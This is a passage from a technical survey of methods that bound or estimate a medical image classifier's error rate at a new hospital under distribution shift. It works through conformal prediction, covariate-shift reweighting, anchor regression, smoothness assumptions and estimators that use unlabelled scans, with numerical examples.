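One reason to doubt this assumption is that, unless two hospitals tie for the highest true error rate, the hospital with the highest rate cannot be a mixture of the other 19. The 1/21 in the rank argument allows for the chance that the new hospital has a higher rate than all 20. The assumption is more plausible for narrower groups that occur at every hospital, such as departments or diseases.

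Wang, Bakman and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts*, use groups of this kind. They train a second classifier to estimate the probability λₖ that a new input comes from each known group k. The threshold is the lowest score q for which

Σ λₖ × mₖ(q)/(nₖ + 1) ≥ 1 − α,

where nₖ is the number of calibration cases in group k and mₖ(q) is how many of them have a score of q or less. If a threshold covers about 95% of outpatients and 80% of emergency patients, it covers 87.5% of an even mixture. For a 90% target, it would have to be higher.

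One test of the weighted methods used photographs sorted into 26 groups of related objects, with 100 simulated mixtures of those groups and a 95% coverage target. Ordinary conformal prediction fell below the target on some mixtures. Calibrating to the hardest group met the target on every mixture but gave much more coverage than necessary. The weighted methods stayed close to 95%, but every mixture contained only known groups, so the experiment did not test the main assumption.

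The method also needs accurate group probabilities. Wang and colleagues prove coverage if these probabilities are exactly right, and under weaker conditions that require them to be right on average in every possible deployment mixture. Even these are hard to meet when groups overlap. If a scan could come from either of two departments, the correct probability depends on how many patients each department has at the new hospital, which the method was supposed to work out.

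*Coverage-Guaranteed Prediction Sets for Out-of-Distribution Data* (Zou and Liu, 2024) relaxes the assumption by letting the deployment distribution lie within a given radius of some mixture of the known sites. Its bound starts from the hardest known site and adds a margin for the radius. Suppose the highest true error rate among the 20 hospitals is 8% and the radius is a chi-squared distance. The worst-case error rate then stays within 10% only up to a radius of 0.0054, about a tenth of the 0.053 that was tolerable around a historical error rate of 5%. The allowed distributions still exclude children if no past hospital treated any.

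### Targeting a quantile of risk

The hospital's requirement can also apply directly to error rates. *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization* (2022) defines a model as generalising "with risk t at level α" if its risk in a randomly drawn environment is at most t with probability at least α. Here α is the desired probability of success, not a tolerated share of misses. For the classifier, t would be 10% and α might be 95%. The method trains a model to minimise t for a chosen α, instead of minimising the risk in the worst possible environment.

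Estimating a high quantile from 20 hospitals requires either the rank argument or an assumption about the shape of the distribution. If the observed error rates have a standard deviation of 1.8 percentage points, and sampling noise alone would produce about 1 point, then subtracting the variances gives a standard deviation of about 1.5 points for the true rates. If the true rates follow a bell curve centered on 5%, then 95% of hospitals have true error rates below 7.5% and 99% are below 8.5%.

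The rank argument cannot support a 99% claim from 20 hospitals, so the additional confidence comes entirely from assuming a bell curve. Suppose one hospital in 50 has a scanner whose images the classifier cannot read. There is a 67% chance that none of the 20 hospitals has one. The bell curve could then fit the record well but greatly understate the risk at the worst 2% of hospitals.

The quantile method fits a smooth curve to the risks in the training environments. *How Does Distribution Matching Help Domain Generalization* (2024) calls it questionable to use that curve for the risks in new environments.

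### When sites or periods are not exchangeable

All the 1/(m + 1) bounds depend on how the new site was selected. The developers can ask whether someone who knew how each hospital was selected, but had not seen any results, would have a reason to expect the 21st to have the highest error rate.

We would have reason to doubt that the new hospital is exchangeable with the 20 past ones if it wanted the classifier because it has no radiologist at night and receives unusually difficult emergency cases. Its share of emergencies might then be higher than at any past hospital. That alone is weak evidence against exchangeability, because an exchangeable hospital would have the highest share once in 21 times, and if we compared 30 characteristics, we would expect it to rank highest on one or two by chance. An extreme value is stronger evidence when the characteristic is related to why the hospital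 wanted the classifier.

The developers can still make a weaker claim if they can put an upper limit on how strongly the selection favoured difficult hospitals. Suppose the hospital with the highest error rate was at most three times as likely as any of the others to become the new site. The chance that the new site has a higher error rate than all past ones is then at most 3/(3 + 20), or 13%, so the confidence falls from 95% to 87%. No such limit exists if the selection guaranteed a kind of hospital that the record lacks, such as a children's hospital.

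Time periods raise a different problem because error rates can trend over time. After 20 quarters of data from one hospital, the next quarter has a 1/21 chance of being the worst if the quarters are exchangeable, but it will probably be the worst if errors are rising steadily. Developers can check for a rising trend by counting how often the error rate reaches a new high. In 20 exchangeable quarters, this happens 3.6 times on average, counting the first quarter, so 12 new highs would be strong evidence of a trend.

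The developers could then rank each quarter's departure from the trend instead of its error rate. Suppose the trend rises by 0.2 percentage points a quarter, from 3.1% to 6.9%, and the largest departure above it is 0.9 points. The trend predicts 7.1% for the next quarter, so adding 0.9 points gives a limit of about 8%. This limit is valid only if the trend continues and the departures are exchangeable, and neither would be likely if the hospital replaced its scanners.

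If the 20 past hospitals all volunteered, their results may show no sign of a problem, because volunteers can be exchangeable with one another. The developers would have to compare them with other hospitals on information from outside the record, such as staffing or the age of equipment. Even if the two groups looked similar, their error rates could differ for reasons that nobody recorded. The bound therefore applies to the 21st hospital only if it joined in the same way.

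Inviting hospitals at random from a national list would support a broader claim, but only if nearly all of them agreed to take part. Suppose the developers invited 25 and five refused. In the worst case, those five would all have higher error rates than the 20 that took part. The chance that another randomly chosen hospital has a higher error rate than any recorded could then be as high as 6/26, or 23%.

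## Assumptions that carry a bound to new inputs

If the 21st hospital treats children and the other 20 don't, ranking it among them gives no bound. To get one, the developers need an assumption that connects the new hospital's patients to past ones. They might assume that a given scan still implies the same diagnosis, that hospitals differ only in the ways they have differed before, or that errors grow at a limited rate as conditions move away from those already tested.

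### The same relation between input and outcome

Under covariate shift, only the frequencies of inputs change, so the developers can calculate the new risk by reweighting past cases. The density ratio w(x) is the frequency of input x in deployment divided by its frequency in the past, and

deployment risk = E_P[w(x) × loss],

where E_P is the average over the historical distribution. If emergencies rise from 20% to 50% of cases, each past emergency case gets a weight of 2.5 and each outpatient case a weight of 0.625. The weighted error rate is 0.2 × 2.5 × 13% + 0.8 × 0.625 × 3% = 8%, the figure calculated earlier.

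Reweighting increases the sampling error. A weighted loss can be as high as 2.5 instead of 1, so for 10,000 cases Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of 2.5 × 1.22, or 3.1 percentage points. The upper limit is then 11.1%, and the hospital would have to reject the classifier. A normal approximation that uses the variance of the weighted losses puts the limit at about 8.7%.

The effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², is a common rule of thumb for how much precision weighting loses. Suppose a group makes up 5% of 1,000 past cases and half of the new hospital's cases. Its 50 past cases get a weight of 10 each, and the other 950 get 0.526 each. The effective sample size is about 190, so the 1,000 weighted cases give roughly as much precision as 190 cases from the new hospital. In large samples the formula becomes n/(1 + χ²), where χ² is the chi-squared distance between the old and new mix of inputs,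 which is 4.26 in this example.

*Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (Pournaderi, 2026) shows that no rule for setting a threshold from m past cases can entirely avoid this loss of precision. For each rule and each covariate shift, some pattern of error scores makes coverage deviate from its target by an amount on the order of √((1 + χ²) × α(1 − α)/m), where α is the tolerated share of misses.

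### Weighted conformal prediction

Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, combine the density ratio with conformal prediction. The split version works as follows:

1. Give the error score of each calibration case the weight w(x).
2. Calculate w(x) for the new patient and place that weight at an infinite score, because the patient's true score is unknown.
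3. Divide all the weights by their sum.
4. Set the threshold at the lowest score where the accumulated weight reaches the target coverage.

Ordinary conformal prediction treats every patient as equally likely to be the new one. Under covariate shift, if one kind of patient is ten times as common at the new hospital, a patient of that kind is ten times as likely to be the new one, and the weights account for this. Coverage is at least the target if the relation between input and outcome stays the same, the density ratio is known up to a constant factor, and every deployment input lies within the historical support, a condition called overlap.

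The weight at infinity determines when the system abstains. In the example with 1,000 cases, the past weights add up to about 1,000. A new patient with a weight of 10 puts about 1% of the total at infinity, which has little effect. A patient with a weight above 111 puts more than 10% there, so at 90% coverage the system has to list every diagnosis. A child's scan has an infinite weight, so the system always abstains.

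Tibshirani and colleagues tested weighted conformal prediction on 1,503 measurements of the noise made by aircraft wings, with five input variables and a coverage target of 90%. They created a covariate shift by resampling the test data so that some inputs became more common. Over 5,000 random splits, ordinary conformal prediction covered 82.2% of the shifted cases on average, and the weighted version covered 90.8%. Weighting also made coverage vary more from split to split, by about as much as would be expected from the smaller effective sample size.

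Angelopoulos and colleagues explain that the same method can handle label shift, with weights that depend on the outcome instead of the input. If the share of patients with a disease rises from 10% to 30%, past patients with the disease get a weight of 3 and those without it get a weight of 0.78.

Pournaderi also bounds the coverage likely from a single calibration sample, rather than the average over samples. In the main example, a group rises from 0.05% to 1% of cases, so its density ratio is about 21. A method that relies on the largest ratio treats the calibration set as 21 times smaller than it is, although the change affects only one new patient in 100 and the chi-squared distance is only 0.2. With 10,000 calibration cases and a 95% coverage target, Pournaderi's formula limits the share of misses to 6.2% with 95% confidence, compared with 8.4% for a version that uses only the largest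 ratio.

Both versions need an upper limit on the density ratio. As Pournaderi points out, the largest ratio in a sample doesn't provide one, because a rarer group with a higher ratio may be missing from the sample.

### Estimating the weights

The developers will rarely know the density ratio. A common way to estimate it is to train a second classifier to tell new scans from old ones. If the classifier is trained on equal numbers of both and gives a scan a probability p of being new, the estimated ratio is p/(1 − p). On the aircraft data, two kinds of classifier each gave average coverage of 91.0%. This test was fairly easy, because the data had only five inputs and one of the classifiers had exactly the right mathematical form for the artificial shift.

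The other kind of classifier, a random forest, sometimes gave a probability of 1 that a case was new, which made the weight infinite. Tibshirani and colleagues therefore kept p between 0.01 and 0.99. This was reasonable because they knew that the old and new data overlapped, but the same step could be dangerous at the 21st hospital. If 10% of its patients are children, the estimated weight is 0.9 for adults and is capped at 99 for children. With 1,000 adult calibration cases, 99/(900 + 99), or 9.9%, of the weight is then at infinity when the patient is a child. This is just below 10%, so the system would return an ordinary-looking list of diagnoses for the child, using a threshold based entirely on adults.

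The developers could detect this problem from the average weight of past cases, which is 1 when there is full overlap. Here it is 0.9, and the missing 0.1 is the share of patients with no past counterpart. The conformal method divides the weights by their sum, which hides the shortfall, so the developers should check the average before this step.

Cai, Jiang and Li (2024), in *Out-of-distribution Robust Optimization*, use estimated ratios in planning problems with unknown costs. They draw a box around the predicted costs and enlarge it until such boxes contain the true costs in a chosen weighted share of past cases. The planner then picks the decision that does best under the worst costs in the box. Coverage differs from the target by at most

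(1/(m + 1)) × (largest weight/smallest weight) + d,

where m is the number of past cases used to set the size of the box, and d is the total variation distance between the true deployment distribution and the estimated one. Without reweighting, d is the distance between the deployment and historical distributions. Estimated weights therefore improve this bound only if they bring the estimated distribution close enough to the true one.

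The table shows coverage, against a target of 80%, in a simulation by Cai and colleagues that shifted the average of every input by one standard deviation. Kernel mean matching chooses weights that make the old inputs resemble the new ones on average. The second column gives n/(1 + χ²), calculated from the true weights.

| Inputs | Effective cases out of 1,000 | No reweighting | Kernel mean matching | Weights from a classifier |
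|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 135 | 78% | 75% | 78% |
| 4 | 18 | 55% | 84% | 81% |
| 8 | Fewer than 1 | 42% | 75% | 83% |

Reweighting helped a lot with four or eight inputs, but with two inputs, kernel mean matching did slightly worse than no reweighting. The 83% in the last row is encouraging, though the theory doesn't explain much of it. The true weights would have left less than one effective case, so the estimated weights were probably much less extreme than the true ones.

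Cai and colleagues also compare covariate shift with a general worst-case set. In their example, a planner chooses a position between −1 and 1, and choosing 0 avoids all risk. Suppose the target is 80%, the input and the noise in the cost have equal variance, and the average input rises by two standard deviations. A planner who assumes covariate shift then chooses 0 in about 12% of cases, compared with more than 95% for a planner who guards against every shift of that size in the averages, including shifts that change how cost depends on the input.

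Recording more inputs makes a stable relation between inputs and outcome more plausible, because fewer causes of the outcome remain hidden. But it also makes overlap less likely and the density ratio harder to estimate. Tibshirani and colleagues suggest a way to avoid these problems when a simple variable causes the whole shift. If each department has the same mix of patients at every hospital, the 21st hospital only has to report its share of emergencies, and the developers can calculate the weights without comparing scans.

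Labelled cases from the new hospital can show that the relation has changed. The developers would expect about 13 errors among 100 of its emergency patients, so 25 would be strong evidence against the assumption of covariate shift. Before they have these labels, the developers can reweight one past hospital's cases to predict another's error rate. This adjustment often fell short in the replication projects described earlier.

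### Unknown drift

Sometimes the developers expect the data to drift but can't say how. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, give a bound for this situation. The user assigns each past case a weight between 0 and 1 before seeing the data, with higher weights for cases that probably resemble the next one. If the cases are independent, the loss of coverage is at most

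2 × Σ wᵢdᵢ / (1 + Σ wᵢ),

where dᵢ is the total variation distance between the distribution of past case i and that of the new case. The factor of 2 appears because the proof swaps the new case with a past one, which changes the distribution in two places.

Suppose a hospital has 500 cases from each of the last 20 quarters, and the distribution moves by at most 1% per quarter. The distribution of cases from one quarter ago is then within 1% of the next case's distribution, and that from 20 quarters ago is within 20%. With equal weights, the average distance is 10.5%. The guarantee falls by twice the average distance, so a 90% target guarantees only 69% coverage. If the hospital uses only the last four quarters, the average distance falls to 2.5% and the guarantee rises to 85%, but the threshold depends on 2,000 cases instead of 10,000. Giving every past case zero weight would remove the loss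 of coverage, but the system would abstain on every case.

The earlier form of weighted conformal prediction corrects for a known covariate shift. Barber and colleagues' weights don't require a stable relation between inputs and outcomes or overlap between old and new inputs, and they don't reduce coverage if the data turn out to be exchangeable. On a record of Australian electricity use, the coverage of ordinary conformal prediction fell far below its 90% target for a long period, while the coverage of their weighted version stayed close to it.

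But the bound needs a limit on the distances, and Barber and colleagues call the result "meaningless" if the possible loss is extremely large. Past data can show that an assumed limit is too low. For example, if the share of cases with an error score above 0.8 rises from 10% to 15% between two quarters, and there are too many cases for this to be chance, the distribution moved by at least 5%. But past data can't show that the next move will be small. A stronger version of the bound counts only changes in the error scores, so a change in patients that doesn't affect the classifier's errors causes no loss.

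### The same mechanism in every environment

Anchor regression allows the relation between input and outcome to differ between hospitals, but assumes that the underlying causes work in the same way everywhere. Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018), in *Anchor regression*, developed it for linear models that predict a number. Suppose the same 20 hospitals also use a model that predicts how many days a patient will stay. The assumption is that the data follow

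(X, Y, H) = B(X, Y, H) + ε + MA.

X stands for the inputs, Y for the outcome, and H for hidden (unrecorded) variables such as frailty. The matrix B describes how these variables affect one another, and ε is random noise. The anchor A is the variable that distinguishes the environments, here the hospital, and M describes how it shifts the other variables. B, M and the distribution of ε must be the same in every environment. The anchor may directly affect X, Y and H, but *Distributional Anchor Regression* (2021) notes that none of them may affect the anchor.

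With hospitals as anchors, the method chooses the model that minimises

(average squared error within hospitals) + γ × (average squared mean error of a hospital).

The first term measures errors after subtracting each hospital's mean error. With γ = 1, the sum is the ordinary mean squared error, so the method is ordinary least squares regression. A larger γ favours models whose mean error is similar at every hospital, even if they are less accurate overall. *Deconfounding and Causal Regularization for Stability and External Validity* (2020) states that the sum is exactly the highest expected squared error under any new shift that is in the directions seen in the past and has a mean square at most γ times that of past shifts.

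Suppose the first term is 4.0 and hospitals have a typical mean error of half a day, so the second term is 0.25 × γ. In past conditions γ is 1, so the mean squared error is 4.25 and the typical error, its square root, is 2.06 days. If a new hospital's shift is up to twice as large as the typical past one, γ is 4 and the worst-case mean squared error is 5.0, a typical error of 2.24 days. If it is up to three times as large, γ is 9 and the worst case is 6.25, a typical error of 2.5 days. These figures ignore sampling error, which can be large when the data come from only 20 hospitals.

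The developers also have to account for how many directions hospitals differ in. If hospitals differ in only one direction, such as average age, a typical past hospital corresponds to γ = 1. If they differ in five unrelated directions, the set needs γ = 5 to include the average past hospital. Covering each of 20 hospitals of equal size could require a γ of up to 20. A γ of 4 may therefore sound cautious but exclude many of the hospitals already in the record.

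*Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression* (2025) applies the method to intensive-care data. It describes the guarantee as covering new environments whose shifts resemble those in the training data but are larger, and gives PICdb, a database of children in intensive care, as an example of a new environment. Because the model is linear, the guarantee can extend to patients outside the historical support, which reweighting cannot do. But it covers children only if they differ from adults in the same directions that adult hospitals differ from one another, and the same linear equations hold for both groups.

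The developers can partly check the directions without labels. If they can't reach the new hospital's average inputs by scaling and adding the differences among past hospitals, the guarantee doesn't apply. Twenty hospitals can differ from one another in at most 19 independent directions, and a scan has thousands of pixels, so a new scanner would almost certainly shift the raw images in a new direction. Anchor regression is therefore better suited to short lists of measurements than to raw images. The model also assumes that ε has the same distribution everywhere, so a different amount of random error at one of the past hospitals would contradict it.

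### Shifts in new directions

Some protection is still possible when the deployment distribution shifts in a direction that no past environment showed. In *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified*, Kostin, Gnecco and Yang (2025) study a similar linear model, in which environments shift only the inputs. Suppose average body weight was the same at all 20 hospitals. Within each hospital, heavier patients may have stayed longer, but a hidden cause such as chronic illness could explain part of that association. The past data then can't show how the length of stay would change if a whole hospital had lighter patients. Many possible effects of body weight fit these data equally well, and each implies a different worst-case risk.

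Kostin and colleagues take the highest of these risks. For a single new direction, it adds

s² × (c + |b|)²

to the worst-case squared error. Here s is the size of the shift in the new direction, b is the weight that the model gives to that direction, and c is the largest effect that the true mechanism could have there. Without a limit on c, the worst case is infinite. Kostin and colleagues obtain one by assuming that the combined size of all the true effects is at most C. If C is 0.5 and the past data establish effects with a combined size of 0.3, then c = √(0.5² − 0.3²) = 0.4.

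Suppose the new hospital's patients are two units lighter on the scale of these effects. A model that ignores body weight adds 4 × 0.4² = 0.64 to the worst case, while a model that gives it a weight of 0.2 adds 4 × 0.6² = 1.44. If both models had a worst case of 5.0 for familiar shifts, their worst cases are now 5.64 and 6.44. The best model ignores new directions when the shifts in them are large, but when the shifts are small, some use of body weight can be worthwhile because it improves ordinary predictions.

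The best choice of method therefore depends on the kind of shift. Kostin and colleagues tested this on gene activity in single cells. They predicted the activity of each of 28 genes from the three genes most correlated with it. The training data combined unaltered cells with cells in which researchers had suppressed one of those three genes. When the test data came from cells with the same gene suppressed, anchor regression was among the best methods. When some of the test data came from cells with a different gene suppressed, anchor regression did worse than ordinary least squares. Kostin and colleagues' own method did better than both, and its advantage grew with the share of these cells in the test data.

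When a method is selected by its results on past hospitals and all the test shifts resemble the training shifts, the comparison may favour a method that does worse than plain regression under a shift in a new direction. The theory covers only linear models with squared error, so it gives no bound for the diagnostic classifier. It does show that the bound in a new direction depends on C, which cannot be determined from the past environments alone.

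### A limit on how fast errors grow

A smoothness assumption states such a limit directly. Let r(x) be the expected error under condition x, and let L be the most that it can change per unit of distance. Then

r(x) ≤ r(x₀) + L × distance(x, x₀)

for any tested condition x₀. If a system's expected error is 2 units at 30°C and grows by at most 0.1 units per degree, it is at most 3 units at 40°C. If the 2 is an estimate with an upper confidence limit of 2.3, the bound becomes 3.3.

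With several tested conditions, each gives its own bound and the developers can use the lowest. In 1934, McShane and Whitney separately published results on extending functions beyond the points where they are known. These results imply that the lowest bound can't be improved without further assumptions, because taking the lowest bound at every x gives a function that fits the tested values and never changes faster than L. The error at 40°C could therefore be 3. *Distributional Anchor Regression* credits Christiansen and colleagues with a more recent, causal framework for deciding what assumptions a model needs to generalise to new distributions, and how far it can do so.

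For the diagnostic classifier, the condition could be age. Each diagnosis is either right or wrong, but the error rate may change gradually with age. Suppose the classifier errs on 5% of 18-year-olds, and its error rate rises by at most 2 percentage points for each year below 18. For children with an average age of 8, the error rate is then at most 25%. If they make up 10% of patients and adults keep their 5% error rate, the overall rate is at most 7%. The hospital's limit allows an error rate of up to 55% among children, which corresponds to a rise of 5 percentage points per year.

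The starting point also has to be measured well. If the record contains only 100 patients near 18, with 5 errors among them, the upper confidence limit for that age is 10.2% instead of 5%. This raises the bound for children to about 30% and the overall bound to 7.5%.

Past data can show that a value of L is too low, but not that it is high enough. If the error rose from 1.2 units at 20°C to 2 units at 30°C, L is at least 0.08. But a component might fail at 35°C without affecting any measurement up to 30°C. If the error at 35°C turned out to be 2.8 units, an L of 0.1 would be too low, because it allows at most 2.5 units there.

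Developers might try to avoid choosing L by assuming that the error won't grow faster at higher temperatures. The error rose by 0.08 per degree between 20°C and 30°C, so under this assumption it would be at most 2.8 at 40°C. The rate comes from the data, but the limit also depends on the assumption, which the data don't confirm above 30°C.

Monotonicity is the assumption that error never falls as a condition becomes more severe. It doesn't require knowing how fast error rises. If the error is 3 units in a test at 40°C, it is at most 3 at every lower temperature, including untested ones. At 45°C, however, the assumption implies only that the error is at least 3. It therefore gives an upper bound for new conditions only when they are milder than a tested one, such as scans with less noise than any in the record. A classifier trained on noisy scans can violate the assumption by doing worse on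 clean ones.

### Where the limit can come from

If the historical data can't supply L, it has to come from other knowledge. Suppose the system predicts a physical quantity, and its error is the absolute difference between the prediction and the true value. The error can't change faster than the prediction's and the true value's maximum rates of change added together. If engineers build the model so that its prediction changes by at most 0.04 units per degree, and physics limits the true value's change to 0.06 units per degree, the error grows by at most 0.1 units per degree.

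Engineers can verify the 0.04 from the model itself, even for temperatures absent from its historical data. The 0.06 might come from a law of heat expansion or a manufacturer's tests. Those also rest on past observations, but the observations can include 40°C even though the system's own record does not. The developers should still check that the law or test covers the actual equipment over the whole range. For example, a rate of expansion measured in solid metal no longer applies once the metal melts.

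Designers can also reduce the range of inputs that the bound has to cover. The hospital could send every child's scan to a radiologist, so that the classifier is only used on adults. The bound then needs no assumption about children, but the hospital has to identify them reliably and pay for the extra work.

Physical laws of this kind are seldom available in medical diagnosis, so the limit will often come from expert judgement. A paediatric radiologist could consider whether the classifier's error rate might rise by more than 5 percentage points per year of age. For fractures it may well do so, because many growth plates close within a few years in the teens. The judgement is more credible if the expert gives a reason and commits to a number before seeing results from the new conditions.

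A few labelled cases may be better than any of these assumptions. Suppose the 21st hospital labels scans from ten randomly chosen children and finds at most one error. The upper 95% confidence limit on the error rate among children is then about 39%. If the error rate for its adults is at most 6.2%, the upper limit from the original test data, the overall rate is at most 0.9 × 6.2% + 0.1 × 39%, or about 9.5%. The two limits hold together with at least 90% confidence. The hospital would still need to assume that its adults resemble those in the record, but not that error rates are smooth enough to extend to the children.

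## Estimating error from unlabelled deployment inputs

A new hospital usually has scans long before it has confirmed diagnoses. The 21st hospital could send the developers 10,000 recent scans within days, but labelling even a few hundred would take up specialists' time. Unlabelled scans can trigger an alarm when they look unfamiliar, and several methods also use them to bound or estimate the error rate. Every such method depends on an assumption about the shift, because the same scans can fit more than one relation between scan and diagnosis. These assumptions differ in how easy they are to judge and in how much harm results if they are wrong.

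### The classical bound

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, bound the deployment error of every classifier in a chosen class, such as all linear classifiers or all neural networks of one design. Apart from sampling error, the bound is

deployment error ≤ historical error + D + λ.

Any two classifiers in the class disagree with each other at some rate on past inputs and at some rate on new ones. D is the largest difference between those two rates over all pairs. The paper calls 2D the HΔH-divergence, where H is the class. Unlabelled scans are enough to estimate D, because counting disagreements requires no diagnoses. The best joint classifier is the member of the class with the lowest sum of historical and deployment error rates, and λ is that sum.

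The proof compares the diagnostic classifier with the best joint classifier. On past scans, the two disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, and they disagree at most D more often on new scans. At the new hospital, the diagnostic classifier can be wrong only where it disagrees with the best joint classifier or where the best joint classifier is also wrong. Suppose the diagnostic classifier errs on 5% of past cases, the best joint classifier errs on 1% of past cases and 2% of new ones, and D is 4 percentage points. The two then disagree on at most 5% + 1% = 6% of past cases and 6% + 4% = 10% of new ones, so the diagnostic classifier's error rate at the new hospital is at most 10% + 2% = 12%.

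Calculating λ requires labels from the new hospital, because λ includes an error rate there. Suppose the 21st hospital's stricter definition of the disease changes the diagnosis for 8% of patients, while the scans look the same as before. D is then zero, but λ is at least 8%, because any classifier must be wrong about those patients under one definition or the other. The bound is therefore informative only for someone who already believes that λ is small.

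*Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks* (Breitholtz and Johansson, 2023) surveyed 25 bounds of this general kind. Twenty-two contain a term that developers cannot estimate without deployment labels, and none of the 25 papers had computed its whole bound.

For neural networks, the other terms are usually too large as well. A flexible class often contains two networks that agree on nearly every past scan and disagree on nearly every new one, if only because a new scanner leaves traces in its images. D is then close to 100 percentage points. Developers can't compute this maximum exactly for neural networks, and an approximate search may return a value that is too low. The bound also needs an allowance for sampling error,

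4√((2d ln(2m) + ln(2/δ)) / m),

where m is the number of unlabelled inputs from each distribution and d is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the class is. For linear classifiers that use ten measurements, d is 11. With 10,000 scans from each distribution and 95% confidence, the allowance is 60 percentage points, and reducing it to 5 points would take about 2.2 million scans from each. For neural networks, d grows faster than the number of parameters, which is often in the millions.

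Breitholtz and Johansson tested four bounds on handwritten digits and X-rays, in tasks that satisfied covariate shift and kept every new input within the historical support. The bounds limit the average error of networks whose weights vary randomly around the trained values, and they loosen as training moves the weights further from their starting point. With the usual random starting point, all four bounds exceeded 100%. The researchers then trained each network briefly on part of the data, used the result as the starting point and computed the bounds on the rest. This made some of the bounds informative. The tightest one that developers could fully compute reweights past cases, so it cannot cover children if the record contains only adults.

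### Average thresholded confidence

Garg and colleagues estimate the error rate instead of bounding it. Their method, average thresholded confidence, uses the probability that the classifier gives to its chosen diagnosis:

1. Rescale the classifier's confidence so that it matches the accuracy on past cases. (This step is optional but usually helps.)
2. Find the threshold for which the share of past cases with lower confidence equals the past error rate.
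3. Take the share of new inputs with confidence below that threshold as the estimated error rate.

If 5% of past scans have a confidence below 0.62 and 8% of new scans do, the estimated error rate on the new scans is 8%. The past scans below the threshold don't have to be the ones the classifier got wrong, because the method only requires the two groups to be the same size.

Garg and colleagues prove that the estimate is correct, given enough data, in a simple setting where a classifier relies partly on a clue that is sometimes misleading. Suppose the clue is a marker that radiographers usually place on scans of sick patients. When the marker is right, the classifier is confident and makes no errors. When the marker is wrong, the classifier errs on 25% of scans, and its confidence falls below the threshold on 25%. If the marker is wrong on 20% of past scans, the error rate and the share below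 the threshold are both 5%. If it is wrong on 40% of new scans, both rise to 10%, so the estimate is exact.

The share of inputs below the threshold and the share the classifier gets wrong don't always change together. In the same setting, Garg and colleagues show that the method can overestimate accuracy if the clearest cases stop occurring. The estimate could be further off if some scans are of children. If the classifier confidently mistakes growth plates for fractures, there may be no children's scans below the threshold. With children making up 10% of scans, the estimate would then be 4.5%, although the true error rate could be as high as 14.5%.

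In tests, the estimates were off by an average of 0.8 percentage points for natural shifts in ImageNet photographs. For text classifiers, the average error was 1.6 points on product reviews and 7.1 on online comments. On four sets of photographs in which the new images showed subgroups absent from training, the average error ranged from 6.6 to 18.3 points.

Correcting an estimator with labelled data from earlier shifts helps only partly. Garg and colleagues tested this on difference of confidences, a method that adds the drop in average confidence to the past error rate. They fitted the correction on shifts among familiar subgroups and applied it to shifts involving new subgroups. The correction reduced the average error of the method's estimates from 24.4 to 13.3 points, but average thresholded confidence had an error of only 10.2 points without any correction.

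### Agreement between separately trained models

Another estimate comes from training the same model twice on the same data, with different random choices. The rate at which the two versions disagree on new inputs is the estimated error rate.

Suppose 80% of training runs classify a certain kind of scan as healthy and 20% classify it as sick. Two randomly chosen runs then disagree on 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of such scans. If 80% of these patients really are healthy, a randomly chosen run is also wrong 32% of the time. The disagreement rate is therefore a correct estimate of error if the share of runs giving each classification matches the true frequencies in deployment. A match on past data doesn't guarantee this. If every run learned to mistake growth plates for fractures, all the runs would misclassify healthy children in the same way, and the estimated error for those children would be zero.

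Garg and colleagues included the agreement method in their comparison. Its estimates were off by 4.8 points on average for natural shifts in CIFAR-10 and 6.2 in ImageNet, but by 17.9 on the product reviews, 16.7 on the online comments and 24.4 on handwritten digits. Average thresholded confidence was off by only 3.5 points on the digits. The agreement method also doubles the amount of training required.

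### A critic trained to disagree

Rosenfeld and Garg use unlabelled inputs to obtain an upper bound. Their method, disagreement discrepancy, trains a second classifier called a critic. The critic should give the same answers as the original classifier on past inputs but different answers on new ones. If the critic were right, the classifier would have a high error rate in deployment. The method works as follows:

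1. Run past and new scans through the classifier and record either its internal features or its output scores, one for each diagnosis.
2. Train a linear critic on these numbers to agree with the classifier on past scans and disagree with it on new ones.
3. Repeat this with different settings and keep the critic with the largest discrepancy on held-out scans. The discrepancy is the rate of disagreement on new scans minus the rate on past scans.
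4. Add the discrepancy and an allowance for sampling error to the classifier's observed error rate on past cases.

With n past cases and m new inputs in the last step, the allowance is

√((n + 4m) ln(1/δ) / (2nm)).

Suppose the critic disagrees with the classifier on 1% of past scans and 3% of new ones. With 10,000 of each and 95% confidence, the bound is 5% + 2% + 2.7% = 9.7%, and the hospital could accept the classifier. With only 2,000 new scans, the allowance rises to 3.7 points and the bound to 10.7%.

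The bound depends on an assumption about the critic. Let Δ(g) be the rate at which a labelling rule g disagrees with the classifier on new inputs, minus the rate on past inputs. The assumption is

Δ(true labelling rule) ≤ Δ(critic found in training).

The left side is the real increase in the classifier's error rate. Apart from sampling error, the assumption is therefore equivalent to the bound itself, as Rosenfeld and Garg acknowledge. They believe the assumption because the critic is trained to disagree with the classifier as much as possible on new inputs, while the true diagnoses are not chosen that way. A poorly trained critic gives a bound that is too low, so Rosenfeld and Garg designed a new training loss. On average, this loss produced larger discrepancies than two earlier ones.

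The critic is linear because one that could follow any rule would disagree with the classifier about every scan it could identify as new, and the bound would not be useful. But a linear critic can be too weak. If the classifier's features represent growth plates exactly as they represent fractures, the critic cannot disagree about healthy children without also disagreeing about adults with fractures. The measured discrepancy might then be almost zero even though the classifier was wrong about nearly every healthy child.

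Rosenfeld and Garg predicted a similar failure for domain-adversarial training, which trains a model to make the features of old and new inputs hard to tell apart. A critic with discrepancy Δ can be turned into a detector that tells old inputs from new ones with accuracy (1 + Δ)/2. If training keeps every such detector's accuracy at or below 55%, no critic can have a discrepancy above 10 points, whatever the true error rate is.

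### How often the bound holds and how loose it is

Rosenfeld and Garg tested the method on 11 image datasets, including tissue slides from hospitals that had contributed no training data. The table compares it with four estimators and excludes models with domain-adversarial training. Average confidence uses the model's mean confidence on new inputs as the estimate of its accuracy. Confidence optimal transport measures the distance between the model's outputs on new inputs and a set of fully confident answers with the same class proportions as past outcomes. The critic's bounds use a 99% confidence level except in the last row.

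| Method | Average distance from true error rate | Shifts where true error was no higher than predicted | Average shortfall when it was higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 10.6 points | 12% | 11.8 points |
| Difference of confidences | 10.5 points | 17% | 12.2 points |
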